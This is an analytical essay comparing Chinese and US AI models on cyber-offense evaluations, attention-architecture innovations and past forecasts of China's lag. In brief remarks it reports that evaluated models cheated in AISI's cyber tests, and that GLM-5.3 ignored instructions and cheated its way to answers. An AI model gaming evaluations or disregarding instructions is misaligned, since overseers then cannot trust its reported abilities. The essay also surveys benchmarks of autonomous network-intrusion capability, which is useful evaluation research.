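AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models with older US models. Part of the study used 70 short tasks that each test one skill. AISI grouped them by the experience a person would need: 18 for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

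GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released 131 days earlier, although the eight expert tasks are too few to distinguish models that perform similarly. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In his newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark places V4 Pro lower on the same chart, between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was more than eight months older than V4 Pro.

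AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier even at release.

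AISI bases its range of four to seven months on these results; for most of 2025, its range was six to ten months. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well but is too low for V4 Pro, whose lag on the network must have been longer than seven months.

CAISI reached the same date for GLM-5.2 with different tests. It ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and rated the model's cyber skills on par with Opus 4.6, using the same kind of item-response scoring as in its V4 Pro report. The match was loose, since GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and Opus 4.6 had solved 46% in CAISI's earlier measurement. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability on par with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By these comparisons, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

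A lag in months can shrink while the gap in ability stays the same, if the leaders are speeding up. AISI tracks the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the best models can finish with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If it doubles every T months, the leader can handle tasks longer than those of a model L months behind by a factor of

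2^(L/T)

If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means US models can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as Chinese models can. At the same rate, the 2025 lag of six to ten months meant tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long, so the gap in ability narrowed too. But in November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would make the 2025 gap only 1.7 to 2.4 times. The narrowing is therefore less certain than the lags in months suggest.

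### Kimi K3 on an exploit test and the same network

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. They used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model gets a flaw and its patch, and its score is the share of 16 increasingly severe milestones it reaches.

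Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. On average, the US models reached the most severe milestone on 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 reached it on none.

These scores are not enough to calculate K3's lag in months, because the institutes published no score for an older US model at K3's level. The lag was at least 84 days, because K3 scored lower than GPT-5.5, which came out 84 days before it. GPT-5.5's score of 41% comes from CAISI's run earlier in July. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in that run, which differs slightly from its score in the later one, but not by enough to change this minimum.

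The network gives a better date because AISI has tested several generations of models on it. The April figures below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the GPT-5.5 figures come from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Model | Country | Released | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 5 Feb 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
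| Claude Mythos Preview | US | 7 Apr 2026, selected users | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 23 Apr 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 16 June 2026 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 16 July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models in July | US | – | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

K3 completed slightly more steps on average than Opus 4.6, which puts its lag at 161 days, or a little over five months. Its estimated lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index is about the same.

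### First success and reliable success

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole network, and K3 did so 100 days later, measured from Anthropic's announcement to K3's release. But K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, while by July the best US models were succeeding in six or seven. Mythos Preview had also improved, with a newer version completing six of ten runs.

With only ten runs, a model that succeeds 5% of the time would still complete at least one of them about 40% of the time. K3 succeeded once and Mythos Preview succeeded three times in April, but two equally good models would differ by that much more than half the time, so K3 may have matched the April version of Mythos Preview on this test. Equally good models would produce a gap as wide as one success against seven only about 2% of the time, so K3 had almost certainly not matched the best US models of July.

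Over a long chain, small differences in per-step success also become large differences in completion rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that completed the network in 10% of attempts would get each step right about 93% of the time (0.93^32 ≈ 0.1), and one that completed it in 65% of attempts would do so about 98.7% of the time. The steps are not equally hard, though. At 93% per step, K3 should have averaged about 12 steps, but it averaged 17, so it probably got through the early steps easily and failed at a few difficult ones.

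Which lag matters depends on what happens when an attempt fails. In AISI's simulation, a failure wastes only computing time, so a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Retries can also be cheap. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On a defended network, a failed attempt may raise an alarm and end the attack, so the longer lag, to reliable success, is the one that matters.

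### Limits of the tests

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did no special work to draw out their full ability. That would make the measured lags a little too long. A test by the consulting firm Booz Allen shows how much such work can matter. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only one of the 18 models, Claude Mythos, finished an attempt to break into a live network, but a cheap piece of supporting software then closed the gap.

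The network results rest on a small set of simulations, so AISI treats them as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks. They also don't show why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for step 12, or it may have lost track of a long plan. The security company Irregular favors the second explanation. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the model had technical depth comparable to that of US models on bounded tasks but solved none of the long scenarios, on which GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. Clark suspects that open models generalize less well than their scores imply, as might happen if they learned partly by copying US models' outputs.

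The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted way in. Its results therefore overstate what any of these models could do to a well-guarded company, but it is unclear whether this favors one country's models.

K3's overall cyber score should be treated with the most caution because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The institutes ran only some of their tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. AISI planned to run its full set of tasks on K3 once the weights were public, but its blog listed no such study as of 25 November. In July, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may not reflect real skill.

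### GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it claimed scores for finding software flaws that were competitive with those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai had published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2. This time it also held back the weights for two weeks while outside security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

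Outside tests put GLM-5.3 further behind the frontier than Z.ai did. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of Epoch AI's index and finds that GLM-5.3 leads all open-weight models but scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is early 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. AISI had warned in July that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps, and by Barry's numbers GLM-5.3 had not. Barry's six-to-seven-month lag is also longer than the four-month average that Epoch AI found for general ability in the first five months of 2026, though the two figures cover different periods.

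Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in October. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 long scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. This was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, released 59 days earlier. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it cheated on some questions.

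Counting scenarios solved at least once is generous. Since GLM-5.3 never solved ten of the 13 scenarios, its average success rate is at most 3/13, or 23%, and reaching that would require solving the other three every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra on its long scenarios. If these are the same 13, GLM-5.3 was behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when K3 came out in July.

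### GPT-6 Astra and a harder network

US models advanced again in the autumn. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted entry point. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models completed the network in every finished run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

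*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives counts of 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, unlike the versions available to the public. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These caveats limit what the result implies about real companies, but they can't explain the jump from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success on every attempt with GPT-6 Astra.

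AISI has run only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy and expects to test other labs' models later, so the Chinese lag on it is unmeasured. Results on The Last Ones, an easier network, allow an indirect comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones in AISI's July chart, as The Decoder notes, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones only once in ten tries, so it would very probably fail at Zero Energy too. Kimi K3.1 Pro might do better, since Moonshot's extra training greatly improved its command-line work, but AISI's blog listed no test of it by late November. More than two months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, no Chinese model has been shown to match it on Zero Energy.

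## Where Chinese labs moved first

Chinese labs have been first with several methods and products, even while trailing on general scores. "First" here means the earliest published paper or the earliest product that outsiders could use. This test favors labs that publish their work, because a US lab may have used the same method privately for months or years. Google, for example, gave selected customers a million-token window almost three months before DeepSeek published its first memory-saving attention design, and did not explain how it served such long prompts.

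### Latent attention

DeepSeek-V2, released on 7 May 2024, uses multi-head latent attention, which stores compressed keys and values that would otherwise take up a lot of memory on long prompts.

1. In each layer, a learned matrix shrinks the new token's internal representation to a list of 512 numbers.
2. The model stores that list, plus 64 numbers that carry the token's position.
3. When a later token looks back, other learned matrices expand the 512 numbers into a separate key and value for each head.

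DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and uses two bytes per number, so it stores 61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares this with 327,680 bytes for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 516,096 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A million tokens would take 70 GB with DeepSeek-V3 and 328 GB with Qwen2.5-72B. Some of that difference comes from Qwen's larger number of layers, but Qwen also stores 3.6 times as much per layer.

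Qwen2 saves memory by sharing keys and values between attention heads, an older approach that Google researchers published as multi-query attention in 2019 and grouped-query attention in 2023. DeepSeek's new idea, latent attention, was to give each head its own keys and values but store them in compressed form. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the older methods perform worse than standard attention, while latent attention performs better and needs far less memory.

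### Sparse attention that the model learns in training

Latent attention reduces memory use, but the model still has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. In February 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot each published a way to train models that skip most of those comparisons.

DeepSeek's version, Native Sparse Attention, processes each new token using one summary for every 16 tokens of the text, the full detail of the 16 most relevant blocks of 64 tokens, and the last 512 tokens. In a text of 65,536 tokens, that makes 4,096 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones, or 5,632 items in total, 11.6 times fewer than full attention reads. In *Native Sparse Attention*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) expect about the same speedup when the model writes, because reading from memory limits its speed. They measured attention running up to nine times faster when the model processes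 a text and six times faster in the step that computes training updates. Their 27-billion-parameter test model scored 0.469 on a set of long-document tasks, compared with 0.437 for an otherwise similar model with full attention.

Moonshot's Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA) cuts the text into blocks and averages the keys in each. A new token then attends only to the blocks whose averages best match its query. In *MoBA*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Attention ran up to 6.5 times faster at a million tokens, and the model scored 78.2% on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 78.5% with full attention. In these tests, the model used MoBA only to read the prompt and used full attention to write. Moonshot was already using MoBA to serve Kimi's long prompts.

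Sparse attention was an old idea. Lu and colleagues cite OpenAI's Sparse Transformer from 2019, later models with fixed patterns such as Longformer and BigBird, and models that chose tokens by content, such as Reformer and the Routing Transformer. DeepSeek and Moonshot added a form of content-based selection that speeds up large models on current chips and that the model learns to work with during training.

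DeepSeek put a simpler method into its main model line in September 2025. DeepSeek Sparse Attention uses a small scoring network, called an indexer, to choose up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the score of an earlier token s for the current token t as

I(t, s) = Σ_j w(t, j) × ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

Here q and k are small queries and keys, j counts the indexer's heads, w is the weight of each head and ReLU turns negative matches into zero. At a length of 131,072 tokens, the model attends to one earlier token in 64. The indexer still has to process all of them, but this takes little compute because it has few heads and uses low-precision arithmetic.

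DeepSeek first trained the indexer alone for 1,000 steps to imitate full attention, then trained the whole model for another 15,000. The experimental version, V3.2-Exp, did about as well as its predecessor on standard benchmarks and in Arena votes, and scored four points higher on an independent long-document test. DeepSeek has since combined selection with compression in V4-Flash, where some layers select from a compressed history, as *LeanSparse* (2026) describes.

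### Hybrid linear attention in Kimi K3

Linear attention does away with the growing store of keys and values. Each layer instead keeps a memory of fixed size, a table of numbers W that returns a value when the model multiplies it by a key. Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's version, updates the table for each token as follows (*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026)):

W_new = W D + β (v − W D κ) κᵀ

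D fades the old memory, κ is the token's key, v is its value and β sets the size of the correction. The layer computes what the faded memory would return for the new key, then corrects part of the error. For a key of length one, if the faded memory returns 0.6 where the value is 1, and β is 0.5, the next lookup with the same key returns 0.8. An earlier method, Gated DeltaNet, fades the whole memory at one rate. Moonshot's version fades each dimension of the key at its own rate, so it can discard some information and keep the rest.

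A fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text, so Moonshot mixes layers that use one with ordinary attention layers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi Linear* that a 48-billion-parameter model of this kind beat one using full latent attention on every task they tested. It also needed up to 75% less memory for keys and values and generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context.

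Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. It has 69 layers with Kimi Delta Attention and 24 with latent attention, so only about a quarter of its layers store keys and values for the whole text. They take about 28 GB for a million tokens, compared with 107 GB if all 93 layers used latent attention. In K3.1 Pro, Moonshot converted the latent-attention layers to DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Z.ai had already combined all three techniques in GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026.

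American developers built hybrid models, which mix a few attention layers with recurrent ones, before Moonshot did. Examples include Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Zyphra's Zamba2, both covered in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Moonshot was the first to use the design in a model close to the frontier. Songlin Yang, the lead author of Gated DeltaNet, also co-wrote Kimi Linear.

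### Wu Dao 2.0 and CogVideo

Some earlier Chinese firsts were for a model's size or type. In June 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. That was ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 and slightly more than Google's largest Switch Transformer, published that January. But the first Chinese model to match GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Epoch Capabilities Index was Yi-34B, which came out 29 months after Wu Dao 2.0 and had about a fiftieth as many parameters.

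The parameter count was misleading because Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. K3, also a mixture of experts, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Extra parameters also help little without enough training text. In 2022, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat the company's 280-billion-parameter Gopher after training on more than four times as much text.

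Tsinghua University researchers published CogVideo, an early large text-to-video model, in May 2022, and Meta and Google showed theirs that autumn. CogVideo generated video as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text, but the field moved to diffusion, so the early start gave Tsinghua little advantage. Two years later a different Chinese developer, Kuaishou, released a rival to Sora before OpenAI opened Sora to the public.

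### Firsts in release

DeepSeek's R1 was the first strong general reasoning model with public weights, and users could read its full chain of thought. Alibaba had published a smaller reasoning model two months earlier, but it was much weaker outside mathematics.

Kimi K2, released in July 2025, was the first open-weight model with a trillion parameters to compete with leading chat models. The American start-up Thinking Machines came close to that size on 15 July 2026 with Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis rated Inkling the leading US open-weight model, with a score of 41 on its index. Kimi K3 came out the next day and scored 57.

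Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, passed the trillion mark. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro on the coding test DeepSWE, 74.2% to 77.9%, but led 65.4 to 58.6 on Amazon's private software tasks. Those tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, so Ergo might have an advantage on them even if it never saw them in training.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) dates to 27 January 2026, can split a job among many copies of itself that work in parallel. This is a weaker first, because Anthropic's research tool had used several Claude agents at once since 2025, and Anthropic added teams of agents to Claude Code nine days after K2.5 came out. Moonshot was arguably new in training the model to decide how to divide the work.

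### How long others took to follow

A reverse lag is the time from a Chinese first to the earliest equivalent elsewhere. The table gives US equivalents unless it names another country.

| Chinese first | Date | Equivalent | Date | Reverse lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideo, text-to-video | May 2022 | Meta's Make-A-Video, demonstration only | Sep 2022 | About 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V2, latent attention | 7 May 2024 | Mistral Large 3 (France) | 2 Dec 2025 | 574 days |
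| R1, open weights for a strong reasoning model | 20 Jan 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Aug 2025 | About 6.5 months |
| MoBA paper | 18 Feb 2025 | Improved version from MIT and Nvidia | Nov 2025 | About 9 months |
| Kimi K2, trillion-parameter open weights | 11 July 2025 | Amazon Ergo | 1 Dec 2026 | 508 days |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Sep 2025 | Mistral Large 4 (France) | 29 Oct 2026 | About 13 months |
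| Kimi K3, Attention Residuals in a large model | 16 July 2026 | Probably Inkling 2 Small | 12 Nov 2026 | 119 days |

With Attention Residuals, each layer draws selectively on earlier layers' outputs instead of adding them all up equally. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a 594-billion-parameter model, apparently Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, that has this feature. In *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*, Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025), from MIT and Nvidia, use smaller blocks and faster code to match full attention.

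The two attention rows list French models because the major US developers have not published large models with either technique. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* finds latent attention or a close variant in 36 of 138 open models, and 28 of the 36 are Chinese. The American ones include Fireworks' retrained version of Kimi K3 and a small model from AMD.

I would not read that as a 30-month US delay, because American labs often solve the same problem another way. In Meta's Muse Spark Open, 46 of the 62 layers attend only to recent tokens. The other 16 store about 64 KB for every token in the text, more than twice as much as K3 but less than DeepSeek-V3. Closed US models may use latent attention too, or something better.

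### Efficiency or general research strength

Most of these technical firsts save memory or computation, which suggests that Chinese labs were responding to a shortage of chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites technical commentary attributing R1's low cost partly to clever engineering under US export controls. The evidence for DeepSeek Sparse Attention mainly shows that it lowers costs without hurting performance. In December 2025, 19 months after publishing latent attention, DeepSeek itself wrote that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening.

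The other view is that efficiency is a research strength, because a lab can use the compute it saves to train a better model. Moonshot reported that K3's design, data and training methods together gave about 2.5 times as much improvement per unit of compute as its predecessor's. Attention Residuals alone let a model match a standard one with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. These are Moonshot's own measurements, but K3's results make a large gain plausible. K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so Moonshot did not use the savings to undercut its rivals.

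Chinese labs have also been first in areas other than efficiency. K3 led Arena's front-end coding ranking when it was released, and ByteDance has led in video. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that different Chinese companies may each beat the Americans at something different. Gul also notes that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

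I find the efficiency view more convincing for the methods, since none of them gave models a new kind of ability as o1 did with reasoning. I find it less convincing as a judgment of the labs. K3 combines DeepSeek's latent attention with a development of Gated DeltaNet and a way of compressing experts that Nvidia also uses in Nemotron 3 Ultra, and making these work together at 2.8 trillion parameters takes broad research skill. Published papers also probably make Chinese labs look further ahead in efficiency than they are, because an American company that had cut its memory use by 75% would have little reason to announce how.

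## How earlier claims about China's lag turned out

Executives and analysts began estimating China's lag before anyone measured it. Their estimates have ranged from three years behind to slightly ahead, and most are now old enough to check.

### A rule for scoring the claims

If China is two years behind, Chinese labs should reach today's US level in about two years. That forecast can be tested in three steps.

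1. Find the best publicly released US model on the day of the claim, judged by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
2. Find the first Chinese model that scored higher or came within a point of it.
3. Count the months to that match twice, once from the claim and once from the US model's release.

A claim is rated right if its range overlaps the span between the two counts, and close if it misses that span by no more than about two months. Finer ratings would mean little because the uncertainty in a single ECI score can equal five months of progress.

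### June 2023: "at least two or three years"

In a *Foreign Affairs* article dated 2 June 2023 (upcarta, 2023), Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that fear of China was a bad reason to leave AI unregulated. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were "at least two or three years behind", and the three concluded that China trailed by years, not months.

GPT-4 was the leading US model when the article was published. DeepSeek-V2 tied it on ECI on 7 May 2024, 11 months after the article and 14 months after GPT-4's release. A Chinese model first scored higher than GPT-4 in September 2024, 16 months after the article, so the wait was less than two years by either measure.

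The claim seems more accurate if "behind" means the age of the newest US model that Chinese labs had matched. That same month, in the interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding said Chinese labs had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. OpenAI had published GPT-3 in May 2020, and no Chinese model reached GPT-3.5's level on ECI until November 2023. So in June 2023, Chinese labs were roughly at the level of a three-year-old US model.

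The two ways of counting give the same result only if the lag stays constant. The lag was shrinking, so the age of the last match overstated how long the next one would take.

### Three long estimates in 2024

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said on a podcast from Norway's sovereign wealth fund that China was two years behind the US, as Le reports in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*. The podcast came out on 3 April 2024, when Claude 3 Opus led the index. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B matched Opus that September, less than six months later. The lag was also under two years when measured backward from the podcast, because Chinese labs had already matched GPT-3.5, which was only 16 months old.

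In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said the US was ahead of China in AI by "two or three years, probably", which he called an eternity, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 that month, and Qwen2.5-72B matched the newer GPT-4 Turbo about four months later.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a lower figure in a July 2024 interview, though he was repeating a common view. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates his sentence as "We often say that there is a gap of one or two years". He thought the real gap was between originality and imitation. He also estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power, because weaker model design and training doubled the requirement and weaker data doubled it again.

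A fourfold compute handicap amounts to a two-year lag if the compute needed for a given result halves every year, or a one-year lag if it falls to a quarter every year. Liang's figures are therefore consistent with each other, but they give the size of the lag only if the handicap stays fixed, and he said DeepSeek was working to close it. About two months after the interview, Qwen2.5-72B came within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading Claude model in July.

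Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complicates the last two cases. Epoch AI gives its May and September 2024 versions a single score of 132.33, which would put it ahead of both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek's V3 or R1 matched that score seven or eight months after Gemini's open preview, so both claims still overstated the lag.

### Shorter estimates, and one reversal

Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese start-up 01.AI and once ran Google China, gave a closer estimate in September 2024. He put the top Chinese models six to nine months behind and the weaker ones about 15 months behind, NBC DFW reported. OpenAI released o1-preview that month, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it 4.3 months later.

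That autumn, Schmidt told Bloomberg that he had thought China was two to two and a half years behind, but "I'm now wrong", according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. He said recent Chinese models had caught up or were very close behind. At Harvard on 18 November he said the US was falling behind, as Mao and Patel (2024) report in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*.

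"Very close behind" was a fair description, but China was not ahead. Qwen2.5-72B was six points below o1-preview on ECI, and R1 did not match o1-preview until 63 days after the Harvard talk. In six months, Schmidt went from saying the US led by two or three years to saying it was behind, while the measured lag shrank from about five months to about four.

Lee revised his estimate after R1. In an interview that The Kathmandu Post (2025) ran on 25 March 2025, he said China was now probably three months behind in some core technologies, and The News International quotes him as adding that it was "actually ahead in some specific areas". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the same day, and Alibaba matched it in four months. But OpenAI released o3 three weeks later, and Chinese labs took 7.5 months to match it, well within the range of Lee's earlier estimate.

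The security company Recorded Future made a similar mistake. Its *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) put Chinese models three to six months behind on 8 May, when o3 was already on sale. A Chinese model matched o3 almost seven months after that date.

### Claims that China would lead, or already did

*Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’* (2017) quotes Schmidt predicting that the US would keep its lead "over the next five years" and that China would then catch up "extremely quickly". The US did keep its lead for those five years, which ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. But China did not then catch up as quickly as he predicted. Chinese labs took more than a year to match GPT-4, and as of January 2026 every model to lead ECI since 2023 had been American.

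Axios claimed in July 2026 that Kimi K3 had erased America's lead, based on two Arena rankings. K3 ranked first in front-end coding, but on the broader text ranking Axios said only that it beat Claude Opus 4.8, which was no longer Anthropic's best model. The rankings Axios cited therefore showed a lead in one skill and a short lag overall.

Evidence from the following weeks weakened the claim. K3 was far behind the best US models on exploit tests and research mathematics, and four to five months behind on ECI. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first Chinese model to pass Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's scale, 99 days after K3's release.

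That was still earlier than many people expected. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reports that analysts had predicted no Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027. Gordon also called K3 "Mythos-level" on the day of its release, when most of the evidence came from Moonshot. The British and American institutes' hacking results a week later did not support that description.

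### The scores

The table uses ECI for claims up to 2025 and Artificial Analysis's scale for the two claims from 2026. The "months to match" column gives two numbers, the first counted from the claim and the second from the US model's release.

| Claim | Stated lag | US model to match | Months to match | Verdict | Does another measure change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | At least 2 to 3 years | GPT-4 | 11 / 14 | Too long | Yes, right if counted backward |
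| Tsai, April 2024 | 2 years | Claude 3 Opus | 6 / 7 | Too long | No |
| Schmidt, May 2024 | 2 to 3 years | GPT-4 Turbo | 4 / 5 | Too long | No |
| Liang, July 2024 | 1 to 2 years | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 / 3 | Too long | No |
| Lee, September 2024 | 6 to 9 months | o1-preview | 4 / 4 | Close | Yes, right on private tests |
| Schmidt, November 2024 | US falling behind | o1-preview | 2 / 4 | Wrong | No |
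| Lee, March 2025 | 3 months in some areas | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 / 4 | Close | Yes, too short on private tests |
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | 3 to 6 months | o3 | 7 / 7.5 | Close | Yes, too short if the match must score higher |
| US policymakers, July 2026 | 6 to 12 months | Claude Fable 5 | 3 / 4.5 | Close | Possibly, since the date of a match on ECI is unclear |
| Axios, July 2026 | None | Claude Fable 5 | 3 / 4.5 | Wrong | Only for front-end coding |

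The private-test verdicts use Ihle and colleagues' finding that open models trailed by eight to ten months on such tests.

Some claims can't be judged yet. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Chinese AI researchers estimated a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake companies like OpenAI within three to five years, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. That estimate can't be checked before 2029, and a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether it was good.

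Liang's most recent estimate is also unsettled. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, describes minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, which DeepSeek has not confirmed. According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies and aimed to cut the gap to three to six. That is a longer lag than K3 suggests, but the estimate applies only to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which was 11.5 months old when the minutes became public in July. Measured by the age of the US model it had matched, DeepSeek's lag was close to the low end of Liang's range.

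### Why the estimates missed

Some forecasters judged China's progress by its best-known products, which were weak evidence about its best lab. Toner, Xiao and Ding pointed to Wu Dao 2.0, to a Huawei model and to Baidu's Ernie Bot, whose launch event showed only prerecorded answers. They were right that all three were weaker than advertised, but the first Chinese lab to match GPT-4 was DeepSeek, which had not yet released a model when they wrote.

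The chip shortage also led people to overestimate the lag. Schmidt called it China's biggest obstacle in May 2024, and Tsai said US restrictions had "definitely affected" Chinese companies. The shortage was real and still is. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, now Z.ai, combined. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.1 passed GPT-5 on ECI only eight months after GPT-5's release. The shortage probably helps explain why Chinese labs remain behind, but it is a poor guide to how many months behind they are. By November 2024 Schmidt had decided that China had found enough chips, and he then underestimated the lag.

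Public releases don't show all of the US lead. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, warned at the January summit that the gap "may in fact be widening" because US companies keep their strongest models private, eWeek reports. Anthropic's employees had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public didn't get a model of about the same strength until Fable 5 on 9 June. K3.1 Pro's lag is 4.5 months counted from Fable 5's release and almost eight months counted from February. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so the gap between internal models could be shorter or longer than that.

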